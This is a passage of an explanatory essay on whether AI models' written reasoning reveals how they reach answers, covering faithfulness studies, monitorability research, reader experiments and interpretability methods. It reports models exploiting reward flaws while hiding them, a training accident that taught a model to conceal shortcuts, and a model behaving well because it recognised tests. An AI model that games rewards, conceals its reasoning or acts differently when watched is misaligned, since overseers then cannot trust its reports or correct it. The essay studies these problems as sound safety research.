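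The researchers also did not test whether participants understood the advisers. People can rely on advice just as much whether or not they know what it is based on, and in both versions GPT-4o's prose hid the decision trees' actual rules. The researchers could have tested understanding with a small change to the procedure, by asking participants to predict William's advice on each new profile before showing it to them.

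## Written reasoning: does it show how a language model reached its answer?

A language model's written reasoning comes from the same network as its answer and can influence that answer. It is therefore more plausible as an explanation of the answer than an account from a separate program, like the one that produced explanations for Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers, or an account the model gives afterwards, as Claude did with 36 and 59.

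### Faithful and plausible explanations

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer, and plausible to the extent that readers find it convincing. In 2020 the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to keep these properties apart, because an explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and would have approved the same application with a different one. If its written reasoning cites two missed payments, readers will probably be convinced, and will be wrong about why the model refused. If it gives the postcode as the reason, it is faithful, though many readers would think that a bad reason to refuse anyone. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires an experiment, such as changing the postcode and running the model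 again.

Written reasoning can mislead people even when it accurately reports what drove the model's answer. It may run to several pages, and readers may pick out the wrong sentence as the one that mattered. Researchers therefore have to test both whether the text reports what drove the answer and whether readers correctly identify what did.

### Written reasoning as working memory

A language model produces each fragment of text by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out for each one. Writing lets it spread a longer calculation over many fragments. For example, a lender might refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. The model could write that an applicant earns €2,400 a month, already repays €700 and would repay another €350. It could then write that her repayments would total €1,050, and next that this is 44% of her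 income. It can use each written result in the next step, much as a person uses paper for long division.

If a model can't solve a problem without writing, the text must contain something the model needed. Emmons and colleagues, cited in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), argue that written reasoning tends to be faithful in practice on tasks that require it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that training in effect searches for reasoning that helps the model reach a highly rewarded answer, so if training doesn't penalize anything the model writes along the way, it gives the model little incentive to disguise its thinking.

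But a model may not need the text. Claude added 36 and 59 without writing anything down, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some design changes improve reasoning without text. The model also has access to the whole prompt while it writes, so a postcode can influence the verdict without appearing in the reasoning. Because training rewards the answer, the text only has to help the model reach it, and a sentence might do so for reasons that have little to do with what it means to a reader.

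Anwar and colleagues show mathematically why a text that the model needs may still not contain what a reader wants to know. Call the prompt X, the written reasoning Z and the answer O, and let Y be some property of the answer that the reader cares about. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side measures how much someone who already knows the prompt can learn about the answer from the reasoning. The right side divides this into what they can learn about Y and what they can learn about the rest of the answer. Suppose the answer consists of a loan decision and an interest rate, and the reader wants to know about the decision (Y). If the model uses its written reasoning only to calculate the rate, the left side may be large even though the reasoning reveals nothing about whether the applicant will get the loan.

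Harder problems do not necessarily force models to show their work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks, meaning that it was harder to identify relevant things about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. This may be because problems can be hard in different ways. Writing helps with a problem that takes many steps, but much less with one that depends on an obscure fact the model never learned.

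### Do models mention the hints they use?

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by checking whether models acknowledged using a hint. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. In one version, the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. In others, the answer appeared in data attached to the question, or was presented as information the model had gained through unauthorised access.

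If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers adjusted their results for switches that would have happened by chance, then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rates were lower on the harder of two sets of questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

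Anthropic's researchers also tested whether training would make a model acknowledge hints more often. Rewarding it for correct answers to difficult problems did so at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, they trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let the models earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

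These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that readers can't assume that something played no part in a model's answer just because it's missing from the written reasoning. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment also failed to mention that a stocking's position influenced their choice, but position is easier to overlook than a professor's opinion in the text of the question.

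The working-memory argument also applies poorly to this test, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without intermediate steps, so it doesn't have to mention the hint. The low rates therefore don't measure how much a model leaves out when it has to write in order to solve the problem.

Anthropic's design later inspired part of a larger set of tests by OpenAI. *Monitoring Monitorability* concludes from these tests that the most advanced models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is typically more informative. This more encouraging conclusion uses a different standard from the 25% figure. Anthropic looked for an acknowledgement of the hint, while monitorability depends on whether a reader can work out the relevant facts from the text, which may be possible from clues even if the model doesn't mention the hint.

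### Google's training accident

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that works only on the examples used to check it.

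Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

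If the signs of shortcuts reflect how many the model took, then it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. It openly acknowledged about 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number of openly acknowledged shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61% fall in vocabulary is much larger, which suggests that the remaining mentions also became briefer or vaguer.

Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. The reasoning still had some value, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, but a reader could not have known which ones it had left out. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

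### Can training make reasoning more informative?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should go further and reward models for informative reasoning. Their method has the model respond to the same prompt several times, so that each answer comes with its own reasoning. It then calculates how likely the model would be to give that answer after each of the other reasoning texts. The reward, leaving out an adjustment for the length of the answer, is

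log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the reasoning texts)

Suppose a model considers the same loan file four times, writing out its reasoning each time, and refuses the loan on the first attempt. The probability that it would refuse is 80% after the first text and 20% after each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward for the first text is log(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the model were equally likely to refuse after any of the four texts, the reward would be log(1), or zero, because the reasoning would have made no difference to the decision, however convincing it was. Nobody has to judge which reasoning is good, and the method concentrates on improving the least informative texts.

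In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tried a similar reward on tasks where models could take shortcuts. In the mathematics task, for example, the marking program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Without the reward, a model learned to write what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative number. This happened even when nothing in the training penalised the reasoning text.

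Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for completeness, meaning whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The ratings below are for models that were also rewarded for satisfying a second model that read their reasoning. This reward encourages them to hide shortcuts.

| Task | Completeness without the new reward | Completeness with the new reward |
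|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Translating mathematics into formal language | 0.97 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, whether completeness was 0.97 or 3.33, so a reader could not have told from a text's clarity how much it left out.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tested whether the reward could repair reasoning that earlier training had damaged. The researchers first trained a large open model to write shorter reasoning, which lowered a combined rating of completeness and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions. Training with their reward then recovered 56% of the loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss. The paper's summary says the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across its experiments, which overstates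 the results of this one.

The reward can make reasoning more informative in two ways. A model that refuses loans because of postcodes might keep doing so but start to write that they are the reason, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it might start to refuse loans because of missed payments and give those as the reason, which they call replacement. The reward doesn't favour either. Both would help future readers, but only revelation would show them how the model had been deciding before.

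A more serious limitation is that an informative text need not be faithful. The reward measures how well the reasoning predicts the answer, so a made-up justification that gives away the answer can also earn it. When the researchers told one model that it would be rewarded for making its answer predictable, the share of its texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, though they found that this did little to increase the reward. They also report that training made the reasoning matter more to the final answer and that the improvements were correlated with greater faithfulness, which is better evidence than the reward alone. They used language models to rate completeness and legibility, so they don't know whether people would understand the new texts better.

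### Can readers tell which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how people interpret a language model's written reasoning. They first established how the sentences in a text depended on each other. To do this, they deleted one sentence, kept everything else up to a later "target" sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

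The model always chose the most likely next fragment, so random variation could not explain the changes. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases, rated at most 2 or at least 8 out of 10. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

The texts came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 school maths problems. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The reasoning included these four sentences, in this order:

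- A: a remark that James is doing sprints.
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a suggestion to start by understanding the components.

After another sentence about the number of sprints, the model wrote the target, which was that each sprint is 60 metres. Participants had to choose which of A to D, if missing, would change the target. They also saw how the alternative sentence began, in this case "So first, maybe I should find".

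The right answer is C. Without it, the model moves on to planning what to calculate instead of listing the facts. Most readers would probably choose B because the 60 metres appear there, but the model can still find that figure in the original question if B is missing.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions like this. They spent an average of nearly a minute on each and could earn a bonus for doing well. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. That advantage was statistically reliable for this group but too small to be of much use. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI, and time spent on a question each made no significant difference.

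People often agreed with each other, which made their errors look like understanding. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. In one question, about the cost of 16 glasses, the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" People most often chose a sentence that worked out the discounted price, but the target sentence depended on the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, the model went straight on to state the total.

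Scores also varied by model. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Something about Qwen's texts must have led readers towards the wrong sentences. Because scores varied so much, the overall figure of 29% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

### Is the test fair to readers?

The researchers made the test easy in some ways. Each question had only one right answer, the wrong answers were not picked to trick people, and every participant saw what the model would have written instead. Any educated adult could solve the problems, so participants could concentrate on how the text worked.

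But a reader can fail the sprint question and still understand how to get from the problem to the answer. She can check that James runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres without knowing why the model restated the length of a sprint. The test measures whether sentences influence each other, and many of the changes may not have affected the final answer. A lender who wants to know why a model refused a loan cares much more about what would have changed the refusal than about why the model wrote "Wait".

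Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss important influences. If the model could get the 60 metres from either B or the original question, deleting B has no effect, even if the model was using B. Some readers who chose B may therefore have identified a sentence that the model used.

The test can also exaggerate a remark's influence. Because the model always picks the most likely continuation, a tiny change in probability can produce a completely different sentence. Suppose the model is 51% likely to restate the length of a sprint and 49% likely to start planning. Deleting an unimportant remark might reverse these figures, and the test would then count the remark as a cause of the target. Repeating the test with random choices and measuring how much the probabilities change would show which influences are large.

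It is also hard to know what a good score would be, because Levy and colleagues did not test whether people can do this with reasoning written by another person. They might do badly at that too. Participants also had little chance to learn the model's tendencies. The students who studied Metagol's rules applied them successfully to new cases, but readers in this study faced a new target and new options each time, and their accuracy did not change significantly during the test.

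Levy and colleagues say that readers systematically misinterpret reasoning texts. The experiment supports this for the influence of individual sentences in easy problems, where models had the least need to write out their reasoning. Readers may more easily see what matters in a long calculation that the model could not do without writing out the steps. For instance, most participants who saw a sentence about calculating 25% of 16 correctly identified it as the reason the model then divided 16 by 4. The researchers expect readers to misinterpret reasoning in other subjects too, but have not tested this.

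### Shown reasoning and people's own knowledge

People might make better decisions when they can read a model's reasoning, even if they don't know which sentences influenced its answer. For example, they could spot a doubtful assumption or something the model had overlooked. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

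Each participant studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates with advice from a language model. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, as if from an interview. The researchers told participants that the AI did not see this rating. Personality fit carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decisions. Participants first decided by themselves and could change their minds after seeing the AI's advice. They earned money for each correct decision.

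One group saw only the AI's recommendation. The other groups also saw edited versions of its reasoning, with either one line of argument or three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy between the two stages, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

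People relied less on the AI when they knew more than it did, as they should have, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less and benefited less from their additional information. The researchers conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. Three lines of argument were not significantly more persuasive than one, so shortening the text would not solve the problem.

The effects are fairly small, and part of the difference in improvement may come from the starting point. Seeing the AI's reasoning had slightly improved people's decisions in the first stage, so they had less room to improve in the second. Their higher rate of agreement with the AI in the second stage is more direct evidence of too much trust. They knew that the AI lacked the most important fact, and its reasoning gave them only more detail about the facts it did have. Real hiring managers might resist the AI's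 reasoning better because they have more confidence in their own judgement, but they might also find it more persuasive if it used the language of their profession.

How the reasoning is presented matters too, though people may not prefer the format that helps them. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a model's reasoning either as ordinary text or as a diagram of claims, supporting reasons and objections. The diagrams made people better at judging when to trust the model on verbal problems, but worse on visual ones. Yet people found the diagrams more demanding and less satisfying than text on verbal problems, and more engaging and helpful on visual ones.

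### The case against showing reasoning as an explanation

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers and professionals should discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They accept that written reasoning can improve a model's answers, but they object to presenting it as an explanation, because it may not describe what produced the answer. Users often see only a smaller model's summary of the reasoning, or a label such as "reflecting" or "evaluating".

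Lack and colleagues are particularly concerned about language that sounds like a person thinking. A sentence such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" encourages readers to treat the model as a mind. In their account, this makes it possible to think of the machine as something that could judge on our behalf, and people then defer to it if they also believe that it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues don't claim that human-like language is enough by itself. We know that other people have minds, but we wouldn't let just anyone calculate the dose of a medicine. People who defer to a model may go on to assume that, because it reasons well about one task, it is competent at others.

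Lack and colleagues contrast this with how people learn to trust ordinary machines. If a washing machine keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take, its owner soon stops believing the display because she can compare the predicted time with the actual time. Readers of a chatbot's reasoning seldom check it this way. For example, Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-generated summaries click through to the source to check it. They also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random.

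The paper presents an argument and no new experiment. The hiring study supports the paper's claim that showing reasoning can make people defer too much, but it doesn't show that human-like wording caused this. To test that, researchers would need to give people the same reasons in an impersonal style, without phrases such as "let me think". Tsuchiya and Baba's results for advisers with names and faces are some evidence that a human-like manner alone doesn't have a large effect.

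The recommendation also seems too broad, because written reasoning can be useful without being a faithful explanation. A reader can treat it as an argument and check whether its facts are correct and its conclusion follows. She can verify that €1,050 is about 44% of €2,400 even if the model got its answer some other way. Similarly, a mathematical proof can establish a result without recording how the mathematician discovered it. Removing the text would avoid a false impression of transparency, but it would also prevent readers from checking the argument.

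Lack and colleagues are right that users need to know what kind of text they are reading. A lender could label the text as an argument for the decision and say that it may leave out what influenced the model. If an applicant reads that she missed three payments when she missed only one, the lender should correct the error, whether or not it affected the refusal. She can't tell from the text whether the correction would get her the loan, but the lender can find out by running the model again with the right number.

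## Do more capable systems become harder to follow?

A lender that decides loans by a short rule can print the rule on the refusal letter, and Rudin says the lender need not give up accuracy to use one. But nobody has such a rule for a language model or a champion chess program, and some researchers argue that people need not be able to follow the reasoning that works best for these machines. If so, machines may become harder to understand as they improve. A more capable machine might reason better in text that confuses people, or might no longer need to write its reasoning down. It might also use ideas that no person has had.

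### Does confusing text make better training material?

Developers often train a small language model on the written reasoning of a larger one. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning that works best for this training is also the easiest for people to read. The models had to answer questions about facts that overlapped in time. For example, a passage might give the dates of a politician's posts, and the question might ask which other post she held while she was a minister.

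The researchers used four models with between one and eight billion weights, and about 3,800 training questions. They trained separate copies of each model on different kinds of reasoning, always followed by the correct answer:

- the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, which is often long and wordy, from questions R1 had answered correctly;
- summaries of R1's reasoning in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini;
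- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's reasoning and answer;
- correct reasoning that an ordinary program assembled from the relevant facts in the passage.

R1's reasoning produced the most accurate copies of three of the four models. The program's reasoning did worse than the summaries and explanations, even though every step was correct.

The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw five questions, all with the same kind of reasoning.

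| | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, though values such as 3.46 look like averages. The models learned most from R1's reasoning, but people rated it the least interpretable. Its ratings differed from those of the program's reasoning by a statistically significant amount on every measure.

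Length could explain both results, because a longer text gives a small model more to learn from and a reader more to get through. The results therefore don't show that the models benefited from the text being hard to read. Ruling out length would require reasoning as long as R1's but clearly written. R1's reasoning is also ordinary English, and its ratings are above the middle of the scale, so people found it tiring but not incomprehensible. Deliberately wrong reasoning was among the worst training material, but so was the program's correct reasoning, which suggests that correctness alone did little to help.

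People rated how well they felt they understood the reasoning, which is often a poor guide to how well they actually understood it. They did not have to use the reasoning to predict the answer to a new question. The researchers also tested only small models on one task, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems. That result concerns what a small model can learn from, which may differ from how a large model reasons best.

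Bhambri and colleagues recommend using written reasoning only to improve performance, and producing separate explanations for users. OpenAI's gpt-oss models already do something similar, giving people a summary to read in place of the reasoning. Separate explanations would be easier to read but may be less faithful. In the experiment, people who found the summaries clear were following GPT-4o-mini's account of R1's written reasoning, and that reasoning may not have accurately reflected how R1 reached its answer.

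### Solving problems without writing

Stronger evidence that capable systems become harder to follow comes from what they can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's study of November 2026 relates this to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. If the model always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and raising that probability to one in eight through training would lower its perplexity to 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

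A likely reason is that people often state a result without showing how they got it. Suppose a text lists an applicant's income and monthly repayments, then says the repayments take up 44% of her income. To predict "44%", the network has to do the calculation in its layers. A network that is good at this has less need to write down the total repayments first.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without written reasoning. The post also discusses changes in design. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times. This lets a network calculate more before it writes each fragment.

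OpenAI's study also measured how well models can control their written reasoning, for example by following an instruction to keep a certain word out of it. A model with more control could more easily hide what it was doing from people reading the text. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little such control, and described their reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The November study reports that control can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

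Recent models fit this prediction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, in documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

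The result for Mythos 5.2 concerns what the model can do without writing. It may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance, just as someone who can do a sum in her head may use paper anyway. The result for Astra is more direct evidence, because OpenAI's tests measure how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from the text it writes. But Astra differs from its predecessors in many ways, possibly including its basic design, so the comparison doesn't show that greater capability alone caused the decline.

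The decline may also be partly reversible. Anwar and colleagues developed a reward for informative reasoning that helped even with models whose reasoning had not been damaged beforehand. It made unsafe answers easier to predict from the written reasoning and made that reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, earlier models wrote out their reasoning partly because they needed to in order to solve problems. Developers would have to keep rewarding models that can solve the same problems without doing so.

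Readers lose little when a model skips steps they could fill in themselves. An applicant can work out the 44% with a calculator. She loses more if the model combines twenty facts about her in its layers and writes only that her application is "borderline". As models improve, they can skip longer and less obvious steps, which readers will be less able to reconstruct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people can also monitor a system by examining its actions and other evidence, but warns that some of the most useful techniques could also stop working.

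### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

A capable machine could also be hard to follow because its ideas are unfamiliar. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still calculate many human chess concepts from its internal activity. A machine can therefore arrive at some of the same ideas as people without learning them from people.

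Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and evaluating them with a neural network. The researchers compared its preferred continuation with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a pattern in the network's activity that distinguished the preferred continuation from the others.

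Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. (One of the layers they studied has 16,384.) At two successive points, the preferred continuation gives (2, 5, 3) and (3, 6, 1), while a worse one gives (2, 4, 3) and (4, 4, 2). Only the middle number is higher for the preferred continuation both times, so it may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. In general, the method looks for a list of weights v such that

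v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse) at every step,

where z is the network's activity and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Among the weights that distinguish the continuations, it favours lists that consist mostly of zeros, to keep each concept simple. The inequality can also run the other way, for a concept that represents something to avoid.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version that seldom chose the same moves as the final one in the relevant positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from grandmasters' games could describe them too well, which left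 fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied how AlphaZero would play them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
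| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the chess experts improved from 25% to 47%. This is an impressive gain for people with their knowledge, and it was measured on new cases, which provide better evidence of learning than ratings do. But the study was small, and performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

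The study also had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, and none that saw its play in unrelated positions. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than to recognise particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely to affect players who routinely search for surprising moves. Without such a comparison, the study does not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to learn more with the machine's teaching than they could from examples alone.

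One puzzle shows what the grandmasters could and couldn't understand. A grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and only then to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if Black hadn't moved that pawn.

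A good player can follow this plan once somebody points out the weakness, but would find it harder to say what the plan has in common with the other puzzles that are supposed to illustrate the same concept. The researchers describe the concept, but admit that their description may be incomplete and that the exact connection is unclear. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four, so he may have learned to use something that neither he nor the researchers could define.

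The study also provides little evidence about the concepts that the researchers filtered out. Some were too simple or applied to only one position, but others may have been important to AlphaZero and impossible to teach by this method. The results therefore show that people, at least the best players in the world, can sometimes learn unfamiliar machine reasoning, but not how much of AlphaZero's play people could come to understand.

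### Translating internal activity into words

Chess players can learn from examples because each position has moves they can try themselves. To understand a language model, researchers often have to look for words that describe its activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce.

One approach trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation by adding together a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "late payment". Another tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later, and uses this to identify concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country where Mozart was born might represent "Austria" before it answers "euro", without writing the country's name.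 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version of the lens that finds these intermediate concepts more reliably, mainly by discarding the noisiest data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's activations in whole sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

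Suppose the model is reading a loan application and its activation represents both the applicant's job and her missed payments. If the first copy's description mentions only her job, the second copy will probably rebuild the activation badly. Training should therefore push the first copy to mention the payments too, without anyone having to specify in advance what to look for.

But this training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, or include invented details that don't harm the reconstruction, so the researchers tested the descriptions separately. The descriptions became more informative as training went on for all three Claude models studied. For instance, they revealed traits of a user, such as occupation, that the model could have inferred from the conversation.

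Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents did better when they had access to the descriptions.

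*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that a system that puts activations into words can hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to monitor. This concern is serious because a fluent description can be as convincing as the reasons people gave for choosing photographs they had rejected. Independent checks reduce the danger. For example, if the model is described as thinking it is taking a test, researchers can make the situation look more or less like a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Such a check can confirm that one statement, but not the rest of the description.

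### Why two laboratories stopped aiming for a complete account

For years, many researchers hoped to work out the whole algorithm that a network had learned. Creel calls such knowledge functional transparency. Two leading laboratories have since made this goal a lower priority.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind changed course. They were disappointed with progress, including their own, and give several reasons why a near-complete account still seems far off:

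- Networks store many concepts in overlapping combinations of the same numbers, which makes the concepts hard to separate.
- Sparse autoencoders don't rebuild activations exactly, and the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part was doing.
- Models now work through long conversations, use outside tools and choose partly at random among possible next words, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.

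The team had also expected a classifier built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Readable parts may make a system easier to inspect without making it more reliable.

The researchers now favour finding out enough about a model to solve a particular problem. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference to weaken its awareness of being tested. The rate of bad behaviour then rose to about 8%. A sparse autoencoder did no better than this much simpler method.

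The researchers needed to understand only one influence on the model to discover that its perfect score was misleading. They did not know how it decided what to do in each case. Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to use explanations to make predictions that could prove wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. This is close to testing comprehension on new cases, though a researcher who can predict the effect of one change might not be able to predict much else.

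Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. It had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they work together. According to Lindsey, it now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a network has proved difficult, and investigations of misbehaving models often need a quick answer to a narrower question, such as what led a model to attack a real computer system. This work is becoming more urgent because models are doing more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, he says, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

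Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with time and investment. They call the search for a full account one bet among several, but they want more researchers to follow their approach. The two teams' decisions partly reflect how soon they want results. The decisions are still significant evidence about the present state of the field, because both teams had strong reasons to want the more ambitious programme to succeed. Researchers with full access to the weights can now answer some specific questions about capable models, but they still can't describe the procedures those models have learned.

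### Machine-made proofs in mathematics

In mathematics, people can check a machine's result without understanding the machine. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying. Writing 8,051 as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), helps explain why it has these factors. But the program may have found them by trying one divisor after another, and neither the multiplication nor the explanation would show that.

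The AI proofs of autumn 2026 made these distinctions important for research. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, and that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

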